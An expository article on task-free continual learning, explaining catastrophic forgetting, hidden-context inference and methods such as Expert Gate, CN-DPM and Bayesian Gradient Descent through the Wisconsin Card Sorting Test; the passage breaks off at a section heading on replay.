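# Task-free continual learning: inferring the current objective from a stream of experience

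## Learning from a stream with no task labels

Continual learning is machine learning from data that keep changing while the system learns. In task-free continual learning, the learner is not told which task it is on or when the task changes. People face much the same problem in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which David Grant and Esta Berg published in 1948.

*Long-Term Cognitive Outcomes of Esketamine Nasal Spray in Treatment-Resistant Depression* uses a test in which the participant matches each card from a deck to one of four key cards, which show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The correct rule may be colour, shape or number, but the examiner says only "right" or "wrong" after each match. A card with two red crosses, for example, matches the red triangle by colour, the yellow crosses by shape and the green stars by number. After ten right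 answers in a row, the examiner changes the rule without telling the participant.

A careful participant can find the rule by elimination. A "wrong" for the red triangle rules out colour and leaves two candidates, and the next verdict shows which is correct. When the rule changes, the participant can't avoid one error under the old rule unless they have noticed the pattern of tens. Their next guess is right half the time, so each change leads to one or two errors if they remember the verdicts and the cards distinguish between the rules. Psychologists pay particular attention to perseverative errors, in which someone keeps sorting by a rule that the feedback has already ruled out.

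The terms of continual learning fit the test well. The *stream* is the sequence of cards, placements and verdicts, which the participant sees once and in one order. A *task* is a stretch of the stream in which the relation between inputs and correct responses stays fixed, so sorting by colour is one task and sorting by shape is another, though researchers dispute exactly where a task begins and ends. A *task label* would be a sign on the table reading "colour". A *task boundary* is the moment when the rule changes, whether or not anyone announces it. The *objective* is whatever currently counts as success. The *hidden context*, written c, is the unobserved variable that determines the current task or objective.

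Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning for Robotics*, write the ideal response as a function h\*(x, t) of an input x and a task label t. For a card showing two red crosses, the correct answer when t = colour is the red triangle. Without t, three answers are defensible, so the learner has to infer t from the rest of the stream.

Current language models can do this when the rules are few and the feedback is clean. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave the card test to ten models, with the history of earlier moves in the prompt. They argue that the history does not reveal the answer, because the rule never appears in it and the model has to infer it from the verdicts. The best models matched or beat the human participants on text versions, though only eleven people took part. Weaker models had trouble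 when the cards were shown as images, mostly after they had found the right rule. They drifted away from it or returned to one that the feedback had excluded.

But these models started out able to tell red from green and crosses from stars. In continual learning, the learner usually also has to acquire each skill from the same stream in which the tasks change, and still have it when an old task returns.

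### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks are bad at learning from a stream in which the task changes. A network stores what it has learned in numerical parameters called weights, and training adjusts them to reduce the error on the current examples, without taking earlier examples into account. When a second task arrives, training on it moves the weights away from the values that suited the first.

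Researchers saw early on that some loss was likely, but expected it to be mild. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). But in 1989 and 1990, McCloskey and Cohen, and separately Ratcliff, trained simple networks on one set of data and then another, and found drastic loss of the first after only a little training on the second. The loss was far worse than anything seen in people, which is why McCloskey and Cohen called it catastrophic. Later work found the same thing in modern deep networks.

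The same network can learn both tasks if it trains on their examples mixed together, so *catastrophic forgetting* results from the order in which the examples arrive, not from a lack of capacity. The obvious remedy is to keep all the data and retrain on the whole mixture whenever new data arrives. Van de Ven and colleagues report that practitioners in industry tend to do this, even though it takes a great deal of computation. *Replay* approximates this with less computation by storing some past examples and training on them again alongside the new ones.

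A continual learner must acquire new knowledge as well as avoid forgetting, and methods that protect old knowledge often make new knowledge harder to acquire. Freezing a network's weights, for example, prevents forgetting but also prevents the network from learning anything new.

### How much the learner may know

Continual-learning problems vary widely in what the learner is told about the task. A widely used scheme from van de Ven and Tolias classifies them by the task information available at test time. For example, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, can be split into five tasks, with 0 and 1 in the first, 2 and 3 in the second, and so on.

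- In *task-incremental* learning the network receives the task label along with the image, so it only has to choose between, say, 2 and 3.
- In *domain-incremental* learning it gets no label, but the question is the same in every task: is this digit even or odd?
- In *class-incremental* learning it gets no label and has to choose among all ten digits, which amounts to working out the task as well as the answer.

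When the task label is always available, a designer can avoid forgetting entirely by keeping a separate network for each task. The challenge in the task-incremental setting is to do better than this by letting the tasks share what they have in common. In the class-incremental setting, inferring the task is often the hardest part.

Card sorting would be task-incremental if the rule were announced. When the rule is withheld, the task is not task-incremental, domain-incremental or class-incremental. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (Mendez and Eaton, 2022) defines domain-incremental learning as having a single solution that solves every task, but no single placement of a card with two red crosses satisfies all three sorting rules. In class-incremental learning, the input is normally enough to identify the class, as with a picture of a 7, whereas the card alone does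 not show which rule applies.

Lesort and colleagues distinguish task labels that are always available from those available only during training. They also distinguish streams by whether labels signal every change, only some changes, or none. Methods that do without labels are usually called *task-agnostic*, but van de Ven and colleagues point out that this term can mean that the learner does not know the task at test time, that it does not know the task during training, that it is not told when the task switches, or that no discrete set of tasks exists. A method can therefore be called task-agnostic even if it had labels throughout training.

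*Task-free* is a stricter term, meaning that the learner never receives task labels or boundary signals. Van de Ven and colleagues use it mainly for streams that change gradually. In their notation, each data point comes from task t with some probability π_t, and a *schedule* describes how those probabilities change over time. If π_t jumps from 0 to 1, the change is abrupt. If it rises slowly, examples of the old and new tasks arrive mixed together for a period, and there is no single moment for a boundary signal to mark. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, instead define the term by what the learner receives, and allow both abrupt and gradual change. Their definition is more useful here because card sorting changes abruptly and is still task-free.

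A task-free learner may have an objective, and somebody may even state it. Meinert and colleagues treat an instruction from a person as part of ordinary interaction, so long as it communicates a desired outcome without exposing an externally defined task identity or boundary. A kitchen robot told to put the plates away has to interpret the instruction, remember it and at some point stop acting on it. A task label would spare the robot this work by directly identifying which stored skill to run, and a boundary signal would mark when the training procedure should consolidate what it has learned. Similarly, the card-sorting participant knows from the start that the aim is to hear "right", but not how to earn it.

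Meinert and colleagues also want to remove resets, the returns to a starting state that divide most training into bounded trials, or episodes. A reset can act as another boundary signal, since the learner may take it as a cue to reorganise what it knows or change its behaviour. If a restart silently restores an exhausted resource, the agent may also wrongly conclude that the world's rules have changed.

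### The hidden-mode Markov decision process

An agent, unlike a classifier, influences what it sees next. The standard model of this interaction is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s' with probability p(s'|s,a). The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. The current state contains everything relevant to the choice, so a policy π(a|s) can depend on that state alone.

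In a *partially observable* MDP, the agent cannot observe some of the state, so two different situations can look identical. A good policy then has to depend on the history of observations, actions and rewards.

Choi, Yeung and Zhang proposed a special case of this in 2000, the *hidden-mode* MDP. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) describes it as a setting where changes in the environment stay within a small number of hidden modes, each of them an MDP of its own. Writing c for the mode, the world evolves according to

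p(s', c' | s, a, c) = p(s' | s, a, c) · p(c' | c).

The first factor describes how the world responds to an action. This response depends on the context, and the reward may too. The second factor describes how the context changes. It does not include the action, so the agent can neither cause nor prevent a change of task. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) adopts this assumption to make the problem more tractable. Its comparison of settings also shows the value of a task label. If the agent is given the context c, no part of the state is hidden, and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP again, with a policy π(a|s,c) that needs no memory.

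Strictly speaking, the card-sorting test breaks the assumption that the learner doesn't affect when the task changes, since ten right answers trigger a new rule. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, describes a recent version that meets this assumption. Language-model agents had three groups of five software tools that could all do the same scheduling work. Only one group was reliable at a time, and which one changed at fixed points in a 90-turn session, with no hint in the tools' names or descriptions. When the reliable group became one that had never worked before, at turn 40, gemini-3.5-flash-lite failed to call that group in 57% of its turns, and gpt-5.5 in 13%. gpt-5.5 did better partly because it called all three groups in about half of its turns, which gets the work done without identifying the reliable group.

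The hidden-mode MDP is a fairly strong simplification. In *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from a model in which states, actions, rewards, dynamics and observations may all vary with time. They note that benchmarks usually reduce this to a sequence of stationary tasks in which only some of those parts change, often the rewards and the dynamics. Caccia and colleagues use a different restriction, in which each context lasts a fixed number of steps and never returns. This suits the study of forgetting but, unlike card sorting, gives the learner no chance to recognise an old rule when it comes back.

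### Correlation as a cause of forgetting and as evidence

In most realistic streams, neighbouring moments tend to share a task, so the data are *temporally correlated*. This violates the assumption of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, that the data come from one unchanging distribution. Caccia and colleagues attribute forgetting to this violation, because a long run of data from one task makes the parameters specific to that task.

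The same run is also the learner's best evidence about the hidden context. Suppose the sorting rule changes before each new card with probability 0.1, and the other two rules are equally likely to replace it. A participant who knows that colour was the rule for the last card can be 90% confident that it will be the rule for the next. If the stream is shuffled so thoroughly that the rule for each card is an independent draw from the three, knowing the last rule doesn't help, and the participant has only a one in three chance of guessing the next one.

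This makes the two problems hard to solve together. Mixing the examples is the standard way to prevent forgetting, but in a case like card sorting it destroys the information that the learner needs to respond correctly. A network trained on single shuffled cards would see a card with two red crosses paired with three different correct answers, and would have no way to tell which one applied. One way around this is to store longer stretches of experience, as Caccia and colleagues do by replaying whole trajectories to an agent with a memory. Ignoring the context can also cause forgetting. Lesort and colleagues warn that if the learner fails to detect a shift, new training will overwrite unrelated skills.

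How well recent examples predict the next task depends on the task schedule. Halfway through a gradual change, when the old and new tasks are equally likely at each step and the draws are independent, knowing which task produced the last example doesn't help predict which of the two comes next. After an abrupt change, recent examples are briefly misleading, then useful again.

Even a crude use of correlation can help. In a second experiment, Ye told the agents to reuse whichever tool had most recently succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. Ye measured accuracy by taking the share of calls that went to the reliable group after each shift and multiplying those shares together. Accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for gpt-5.5, but only from 0.13 to 0.15 for mimo-v2.5, a less capable model. At least for gpt-5.5, the stream had already contained the evidence, and the agent had used it poorly.

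Sometimes there is not yet enough evidence to infer the current objective. Suppose a participant in a card-sorting task has narrowed the rule down to colour or number and then draws a card with one red star. Both rules match it to the card with one red triangle, so being told "right" does not show which rule applies. The participant can only wait for a card that the two rules sort differently. An agent in a physical environment has more options because its actions affect what it observes, even though they do not change the hidden context. A robot that does not know where the plates go in a kitchen can open a cupboard. However, Meinert and colleagues point out that an agent that explores badly restricts the evidence available for adapting later.

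Mendez and Eaton ended their survey by arguing that most task-agnostic methods unrealistically assume that each individual input contains enough information to determine the current objective. A learner embodied in the real world would instead have to discover its objective by exploring and studying its surroundings over "a stream of temporally correlated inputs". They judged task-free learning severely underdeveloped. Three years later, Pan and colleagues still listed it under future work, and in 2026 Meinert and colleagues knew of no published evaluation in which one agent combined it with the other abilities they want from a lifelong learner.

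## What a single input can reveal about the objective

Mendez and Eaton criticise the assumption that each input alone reveals the current objective (the *single-input assumption*). It holds in their first example, where one task is to detect objects in daylight and another is to detect them at night, because the brightness of the image shows which task is current. It fails in their second, where one task is to detect cats and another is to detect dogs. A photograph of a cat beside a dog has a different correct label for each task, and nothing in the photograph shows which animal the learner should look for.

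He, Sygnowski and colleagues (2019), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning*, describe a related assumption. Their learner receives an input x_t, makes a prediction with its current weights θ_t, sees the correct answer y_t and adjusts the weights. They argue that earlier task-agnostic methods all assumed that, at any time t, a single setting of the weights could fit everything the learner had seen so far:

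f(x_t', θ_t) ≈ y_t' for every t' ≤ t.

A network with fixed weights gives one output for each input. If the correct answer also depends on a hidden context, so that y_t = f(x_t, c_t), and the same input appears in two contexts that require different answers, the network will be wrong in at least one of them.

The condition that He and colleagues describe is easier to satisfy than Mendez and Eaton's. If the input reveals the context, one large enough network can infer c from x and then apply the right rule. But one network can also fit every task without inferring the context, as long as the tasks agree on the answer for each input. In the card-sorting test, a card with one red triangle goes with the red triangle whether the rule is colour, shape or number. Accuracy depends on whether the contexts that remain possible after seeing x require different answers.

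### The best accuracy from one input

The probability that y is the correct answer, given only the input, is

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|x, c) p(c|x).

Here p(y|x, c) is the probability that y is correct in context c, and p(c|x) is the probability of that context given the input alone. In Mendez and Eaton's version of the assumption, p(c|x) is close to 1 for one context and close to 0 for the others.

A predictor that sees only x and answers y is right with probability p(y|x), so it does best by choosing the most probable answer. Choosing at random among several answers doesn't help, because the result is an average of their probabilities and can't exceed the largest. Averaged over inputs, the best possible accuracy is therefore

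E_x [ max_y Σ_c p(y|x, c) p(c|x) ].

If each context has exactly one correct answer, the highest accuracy possible from an input alone is the total probability of the contexts that share its most probable answer. For example, the three rules send the card with two red crosses to three different piles. If the rules are equally likely, each pile is correct with probability one third, so no predictor that sees only the card can be right more than a third of the time on average. A larger network or a larger store of past examples would help estimate these probabilities more precisely, but would not change them.

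Other cards have higher ceilings. Colour and number both send a card with one red star to the red triangle, so the ceiling is two thirds. There are 64 combinations of the four colours, shapes and numbers. In 24 of them the three rules all disagree, in 36 two rules agree, and the remaining 4 are copies of the key cards, on which all three agree. If every combination is equally common, the best average accuracy is

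(24 × 1/3 + 36 × 2/3 + 4 × 1) / 64 = 56%.

A network could score 56% on the whole deck without inferring the rule at all.

Evidence from outside the input can raise the best achievable performance by replacing p(c|x) with p(c|x, history). For example, knowing the last rule helps when the rule seldom changes. The methods that follow do not use such evidence when they make a prediction, so they depend on p(c|x) being informative.

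### Choosing an expert by how the input looks

*Expert Gate* (Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars, 2016) trained a separate network, or expert, for each task, and then needed a way to choose the expert for each test image. Using the most confident expert worked badly, because neural networks can be confident about images unlike anything in their training data. This averaged 48.7% accuracy over six tasks, and only 8.2% on recognising human actions. Training one classifier to recognise the task would have required keeping the data from every earlier task.

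Instead they trained an autoencoder for each task. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. These had a middle layer of only 100 units, which is too few to reproduce every kind of image well, so each autoencoder learned to reproduce the variation found in its own task. At test time, Expert Gate works as follows:

1. AlexNet, an image network already trained on the large ImageNet collection, turns the image into a set of features.
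2. Each task's autoencoder reconstructs the features, with some error e_i.
3. The gate converts the errors into probabilities, p_i = exp(−e_i/2) / Σ_j exp(−e_j/2).
4. The expert with the highest probability labels the image.

The probability p_i estimates p(c|x). It is informative because each task came from a different dataset with its own kind of picture. With three tasks (scenes, birds and flowers), the gate chose the right expert for 99.2% of test images. With cars, aircraft and human actions added, it chose correctly for 97.6%, compared with 97.8% for a classifier trained on all six tasks' data together.

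Some of the remaining errors came from photographs that could belong to two tasks, such as pictures of scenes that contain people and so resemble pictures from the actions dataset. A photograph of someone cooking could come with the question "what place is this?" or "what is this person doing?" Aljundi and colleagues tried activating every expert with a probability above 0.1, which sent 3.7% of images to more than one expert and raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 68.2%. But they could only check answers against the label from the image's original dataset, so the gain doesn't show that the system identified which question to answer.

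Expert Gate did much worse when the tasks looked alike. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports that it scored only 43.2% on MNIST split into five pairs of digits. Each digit belongs to only one pair, so the images contained enough information to identify the task, but the method failed to extract it. A low score can therefore mean either that the input does not reveal the task or that the method fails to infer it from the input.

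### Mixtures that add experts as they learn

Expert Gate did not need task labels at test time, but it needed them during training, when each task arrived as a separate dataset. Two later methods remove this requirement by automatically determining when to add an expert.

*Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Rao, Visin and colleagues, 2019) introduced CURL, a model that learns without task labels or class labels. It models the data as a mixture of components, and part of the network estimates which component an image belongs to. CURL sets aside images that it models poorly. When it has enough of them, it adds a component, initialises it from the most similar existing one and trains it on those images. To limit forgetting, CURL also trains on images generated by an earlier snapshot of itself.

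In one test, the ten MNIST digits arrived one class at a time. Rao and colleagues then labelled each component with its most common digit and measured how often that label was correct. Accuracy was 77.7% when they took snapshots at the class changes, which requires knowing the boundaries. It was 57.8% when CURL took snapshots just before adding a component, which doesn't require knowing them, and 45.4% with expansion but no replay. With replay, the model mostly confused digits that look alike, such as 3 and 5, or 7 and 9.

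CURL's estimate of the task is informative because its "tasks" are clusters of similar-looking images. In card sorting, it would cluster the cards by appearance and get the same clusters under every rule, because the deck doesn't change. Only the right-or-wrong feedback on each sort depends on the rule, and CURL does not use that feedback.

CN-DPM, from Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, does learn from correct answers. Each expert k consists of a classifier, which estimates p(y|x, k), and a density model, which estimates p(x|k), the probability of seeing the image x among that expert's data. Bayes' rule then gives the weight of each expert:

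p(k|x) = p(x|k) p(k) / Σ_j p(x|j) p(j).

The method sets p(k) to the expert's share of all past examples. Lee and colleagues did not use a single network to choose the expert, because a network trained on a stream would forget how to recognise earlier tasks.

During training, CN-DPM assigns each example to an expert using both the image and its label. When each class occurs in only one task, the label alone identifies the task, which Rao and colleagues call the "label trick". CN-DPM also uses the order of the stream. It collects unfamiliar examples until there are enough to train a new expert, assuming that they belong together, which is reasonable in a temporally correlated stream. At test time, it must choose an expert from the image alone.

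This choice was the main weakness. Lee and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, into five tasks. The classifiers averaged 88.2% accuracy on their own tasks, and still did after the whole sequence. But the density models identified the right expert for only 48.2% of images, where random choice would give 20%, and the full system's accuracy was 45.2%. On CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks, the classifiers ended at 55.2% accuracy, the density models chose the right expert for 31.1% of images, and the full system reached 20.1%.

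Suppose CN-DPM had learned one perfect expert for each card-sorting rule. Each rule applies to the same deck, so the density p(x|k) would be the same for all three experts and would cancel from Bayes' rule. That would leave p(k), the share of the whole past stream in which each rule applied. If the shares were equal, accuracy on the two red crosses would be one third again. Estimating p(k) from the last few cards and verdicts would give higher accuracy, but CN-DPM does not do this.

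### Splitting class prediction from task prediction

Kim and colleagues analysed the problem for class-incremental learning in general. They split the probability of a class into two factors:

P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | x, task k) × P(task k | x).

The first factor is within-task prediction, which is all a learner needs if it has the task label. The second is task prediction. If a system assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 within its task, but assigns that task a probability of only 0.5, the overall probability of the class is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

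The probability a system gives to the correct answer is the probability it gives to the correct task multiplied by the probability it gives to the correct answer within that task. Cross-entropy loss for a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so the total loss is the sum of the task-prediction loss and the within-task loss. If the within-task loss is at most ε and the task-prediction loss is at most δ, the total loss is at most ε + δ. Conversely, a product of two probabilities can't be larger than either factor, so a system with a low total loss must be good at both parts, even if its designers never separated them.

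Kim and colleagues then connected task prediction to out-of-distribution detection, the problem of recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data. If every task has a good detector for its own inputs, comparing the detectors' outputs identifies which task an input belongs to. Conversely, a good task predictor can serve as a detector for each task.

They tested this with HAT, a method that nearly eliminates forgetting by protecting the parts of the network that each task uses. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, HAT with a weak detector scored 62.6%. Training each task with CSI, a stronger detection method, raised this to 87.8%. When the task label was supplied, accuracy rose only from 96.7% to 98.7%, so most of the improvement must have come from better task prediction.

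A model that classifies well within a task may still be poor at detecting inputs from other tasks. Bayle, Mermillod and French (2025), in *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?*, give the example of a task with two classes, white horses and white unicorns. A classifier only has to look for the horn, so it can ignore the legs, mane and tail, which would help it recognise that a picture of a car belongs to another task.

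Later methods improved the detectors. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, point out that a conventional detector ignores useful information, because a continual learner has already seen the other tasks and may have stored examples from them. Their method uses this information in a likelihood ratio to predict the task. *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) adds an "unknown" output to each task's classifier and selects the classifier with the lowest "unknown" probability.

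Kim and colleagues explicitly assume in their analysis that the inputs of different tasks do not overlap, but it can accommodate some blurring of the boundaries between tasks. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023), which restates the theory, gives the example of dogs that appear in two successive datasets. The learner can treat the later dogs as extra data for the first task because they are still labelled "dog". This would not work if the second dataset required a different answer for the same picture.

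In card sorting, the three tasks have the same inputs. If the rules are equally likely, the best possible task prediction gives each rule a probability of one third, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. That loss remains on a card like the two red crosses even if within-task prediction is perfect.

Some methods identify the task from a batch of test inputs that all share it. Kim and colleagues call this impractical because test samples usually arrive one at a time. One such method, iTAML, scored only 33.5% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks when each batch held a single image. But in a temporally correlated stream, a learner could combine weak evidence from neighbouring inputs to help tell similar-looking tasks apart. Card sorting would also require the verdicts in the batch, because the cards alone contain no evidence about the rule.

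### Why the assumption is so common

The usual way to make a continual-learning benchmark is to divide one labelled dataset by class. As Mendez and Eaton describe, researchers commonly split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at random into 20 tasks of five. This is convenient because the data already exist and ordinary training on the whole dataset provides a standard for comparison. It also makes the single-input assumption true by construction, since each class occurs in only one task, so identifying the class identifies the task.

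Such benchmarks are still difficult because the learner must distinguish classes that it never saw together. Lesort (2020) used them to study this problem in the doctoral thesis *Continual Learning*, and argues that methods which only protect important weights can fail at it, whereas replay brings examples from different tasks together. Published results that Rao and colleagues collected for split MNIST fit this argument. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, scored 98.6% with the task label and 20.0% without it. A system that recognised the last two digits perfectly and gave one of those two answers for every other digit would also score 20%. Replay methods scored above 90% without the label.

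The assumption is reasonable when whatever changes the task also changes what the learner sees. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a drone that needs different models for flying indoors, outdoors and in a forest. They also tested their gate on predicting the next frames of video from a car on highways, residential roads and city streets. It had slightly lower error than one network trained on all three. The input may also include an instruction. Mendez and Eaton say that language prompts can contain cues about the task. A request to translate a sentence into Spanish, for example, reveals the objective.

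The assumption that a single input reveals the objective is much less reasonable when what somebody wants changes. A kitchen robot may see the same plate on the same worktop when it should put the plate away and when it should lay the table. Unless something visible distinguishes the two situations, a better camera won't help the robot tell them apart. Researchers can build this conflict into a test, for example by permuting the labels of MNIST digits between tasks.

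### Hidden assumptions about future data

Bayle and colleagues argue that many supposedly agnostic methods assume a lot about unseen data. They distinguish task-agnostic learning, in which the timing of task changes is unknown, from what they call agnostic learning, in which the range of possible future tasks is unknown. When all the tasks come from one dataset, they share a resolution, a type of image and a way of defining classes, so a designer can choose a method that suits all of them.

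One simple baseline uses ResNet-18, an image network trained on ImageNet, with its weights fixed. For each new class, it stores only the average of the class's features, and it assigns each test image to the class with the nearest average. It scored 77.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 76.0% of DSDM, a published continual-learning method that uses the same features. On CIFAR-100, it scored 53.5% against DSDM's 63.3%. Much of the performance on these benchmarks seems to come from the pretrained features rather than the continual-learning method.

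They then generated images of random noise and divided them into two classes by an arbitrary flat boundary in the space of pixel values. Simple models could learn the classes from the raw pixels, but classifiers trained on ResNet-18 features could not, because the network had discarded the information the task required. Processing an input can remove information about the context but can't add any, so a pretrained network can't raise the limit on what a single input reveals, and may lower it. Expert Gate runs the same risk because its autoencoders take AlexNet features as input.

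Bayle and colleagues also object to fixed network sizes and to settings tuned on the full dataset. CN-DPM is task-free, but it has a setting that controls how readily it adds experts. In their main classification tests, Lee and colleagues chose a value that made the number of experts equal the number of tasks. On split MNIST, a lower value produced about three experts instead of five, and accuracy fell from 93.2% to 54.0%. Lee and colleagues argue that a designer can choose the value without seeing all the data. For example, a value that works for handwritten letters from a to m should also work for n to z, because the letters in each group differ from one another by about the same amount. This is plausible for letters, but it assumes that future tasks will vary about as much as past ones.

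Bayle and colleagues propose an alternative, OPRE, which compresses images by storing small patches and discarding near-duplicates, then trains a new classifier from scratch on the reconstructed images. It reached 89.7% on CIFAR-10 without pretrained features and could still learn the random-noise classes. OPRE assumes less about what future images will look like, but its classifier still gives one answer for each image, so it would have the same ceiling as the others on a card with two red crosses.

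### Losing a skill or not knowing when it applies

A learner that does badly on an old task may have lost the skill, or it may still have the skill but fail to identify the task. Suppose a network learns to sort by colour, then by shape, and later does badly when colour returns. Supplying the task label can show which problem it has. If the network still fails with the label "colour", it has forgotten how to sort by colour. If its accuracy recovers, it kept the skill but had failed to infer the task. This test requires a network that can use a label, for instance by switching to a separate expert. On CIFAR-10, CN-DPM's classifiers were as accurate at the end as when they had just learned their tasks if the labels were supplied, but without labels the full system misclassified more than half of the images.

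Sometimes objectives conflict because they require different responses to the same input. Unlike forgetting, this *interference between objectives* persists under the usual remedy of training on a shuffled mixture of all the tasks, because a network given only the two red crosses can at best learn that each pile is right a third of the time. Adding the context c as a second input removes the conflict.

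He and colleagues also call this case "catastrophic forgetting" and conclude that a network cannot avoid it without inferring the context. They propose focusing less on how much a network forgets and more on how quickly it recovers an old skill when given the right context as a cue. Speed of recovery is also a sensible measure for card sorting, where good participants return to sorting correctly sooner than poor ones after the rule changes.

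If recovery is the aim, some forgetting can be useful. A network that updates its weights after each verdict can exceed the ceiling for fixed weights, because its weights carry information about recent cards. If it learns fast enough, it can overwrite the colour rule with the shape rule soon after the change and score well above one third on the ambiguous cards. A method that keeps the weights close to a compromise between all the rules would prevent this overwriting and bring accuracy back towards one third.

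## Learning without boundary signals: protecting knowledge and detecting change

Many methods for preventing forgetting need to know when a task ends. For example, after a network finishes training on a task, elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each weight mattered for that task. Without a boundary signal, there is no obvious time to make this estimate. Koh, Seo and colleagues add in *Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior* that it is unclear which past information to preserve.

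A task-free learner can protect its knowledge without relying on task boundaries. It can also try to find the boundaries itself by *change detection*, which means deciding from the stream alone that the process generating it has changed.

### Protecting weights when the loss levels off

Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, adapted an existing method called Memory Aware Synapses, or MAS. MAS treats a weight as important if small changes to it would greatly change the network's output. If g_i(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to weight θ_i, the importance of that weight is the average size of the gradient over N examples:

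Ω_i = (1/N) Σ_k ‖g_i(x_k)‖.

Later training then includes a penalty for moving important weights away from their old values θ_i\*:

(λ/2) Σ_i Ω_i (θ_i − θ_i\*)².

The constant λ sets the strength of the protection. The method stores only an importance score and an old value for each weight, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the stream.

The original MAS calculates importance at the end of each task. The task-free version uses the training loss to decide when to do it:

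1. It tracks the mean and variance of the last few losses. When both fall below set thresholds, the loss has reached a plateau, which suggests that the network has learned the recent data. The method then updates the importance weights.
2. It doesn't look for another plateau until the loss has peaked, which means that the recent average has risen more than one standard deviation above the mean of the last plateau.
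3. It calculates importance from a small buffer of hard examples, the ones with the highest loss, because the last few examples may not represent what the network has learned. The network also trains on this buffer at every step.
4. It keeps a running average of all the importance estimates. Adding them up, as the original method does, would make the penalty grow too large after many updates.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell actors apart from television episodes presented in order. An annotator indicated only whether two sequences of faces showed the same person. Without the penalty, accuracy on *The Big Bang Theory* rose at first but began to fall after the third of six episodes. With the penalty and a buffer of 100 examples, accuracy kept rising and finally matched that of a network trained on the same material once in shuffled order. On *Breaking Bad*, which has more varied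 lighting, the penalty as much as doubled accuracy. It helped less without an annotator, when the only supervision was that two faces in the same frame belong to different people.

Aljundi and colleagues also trained a simulated drone to steer through four corridors using single camera images. It learned by imitating a controller that had a laser range finder. Without the penalty, the network tended to forget the earlier corridors as it learned new ones. In a test with a real wheeled robot in a small arena, collisions fell faster with the penalty than without it.

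This protection slowed learning when new data were much more informative than old data, and it helped least when the stream was already well mixed. In card sorting, the penalty would make it harder to overwrite the colour rule with the shape rule, and the buffer could make this worse. As the network gets better at sorting by shape, any colour examples in the buffer come to have the highest loss, so they stay there and the network keeps training on answers that are now wrong.

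### Letting uncertain weights move more

*Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* (Zeno, Golan and colleagues, 2018) presents Bayesian Gradient Descent, a method that avoids having to choose when to consolidate knowledge. It describes each weight by a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i, which measures the remaining uncertainty about that weight. The same procedure updates both with each new batch of data, whether or not the task has changed, and the result becomes the starting point for the next batch.

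To estimate the gradient, the method draws random versions of the network, with θ_i = μ_i + ε_i σ_i and ε_i taken from a standard normal distribution. The updates are

μ_i ← μ_i − η σ_i² E[∂L/∂θ_i]

σ_i ← σ_i √(1 + (½ σ_i E[ε_i ∂L/∂θ_i])²) − ½ σ_i² E[ε_i ∂L/∂θ_i],

where L is the loss, η is a learning rate and E is the average over the random draws.

The first update is ordinary gradient descent with a step size proportional to σ_i². If one weight has a tenth of the standard deviation of another, it moves a hundredth as far for the same gradient. Weights with a large σ_i can move further because earlier data constrained them little, so changing them should do little damage to what the network has learned.

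The second update determines which weights become certain. When σ_i is small, E[ε_i ∂L/∂θ_i] is roughly σ_i times the curvature of the loss. If the loss rises steeply on both sides of the current value, the curvature is positive and σ_i shrinks. If the loss is flat in that direction, the weight hardly matters to the current task, and σ_i stays large. As they expected, Zeno and colleagues found that after the first task most weights still had a standard deviation near the initial 0.06, while a small fraction had a far lower one. That fraction grew with each new task.

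The method was tested on permuted MNIST, in which each task scrambles the pixels of every digit in its own fixed way. Average accuracy stayed high even when one scrambling gradually replaced another. With abrupt changes, the method did about as well as two methods that were given the task boundaries. But the scrambling can be identified from the image itself, so a single set of weights can solve all the tasks.

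It did much worse on MNIST split into pairs of digits, where it scored 19.6%. The other protective methods in the comparison scored about the same, even though they were given the task boundaries. One reason is that training on 8s and 9s also teaches the network never to predict "0". Zeno and colleagues partly fixed this problem with a version of the label trick, which trains only the outputs for classes in the current batch, and accuracy rose to 46.3%.

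A task-free learner may use the labels because they arrive in the stream, though Zhu, Majzoubi and colleagues (2022) object in *TAME* that the trick reveals the task. A bigger limitation is that the trick would have no effect in card sorting, where every rule uses the same four piles.

Bayesian Gradient Descent also treats the whole stream as evidence about one fixed set of weights, so conflicting rules would push the weights towards a compromise. Xu He and colleagues use the method within a system that also infers the context.

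### Replay without boundaries

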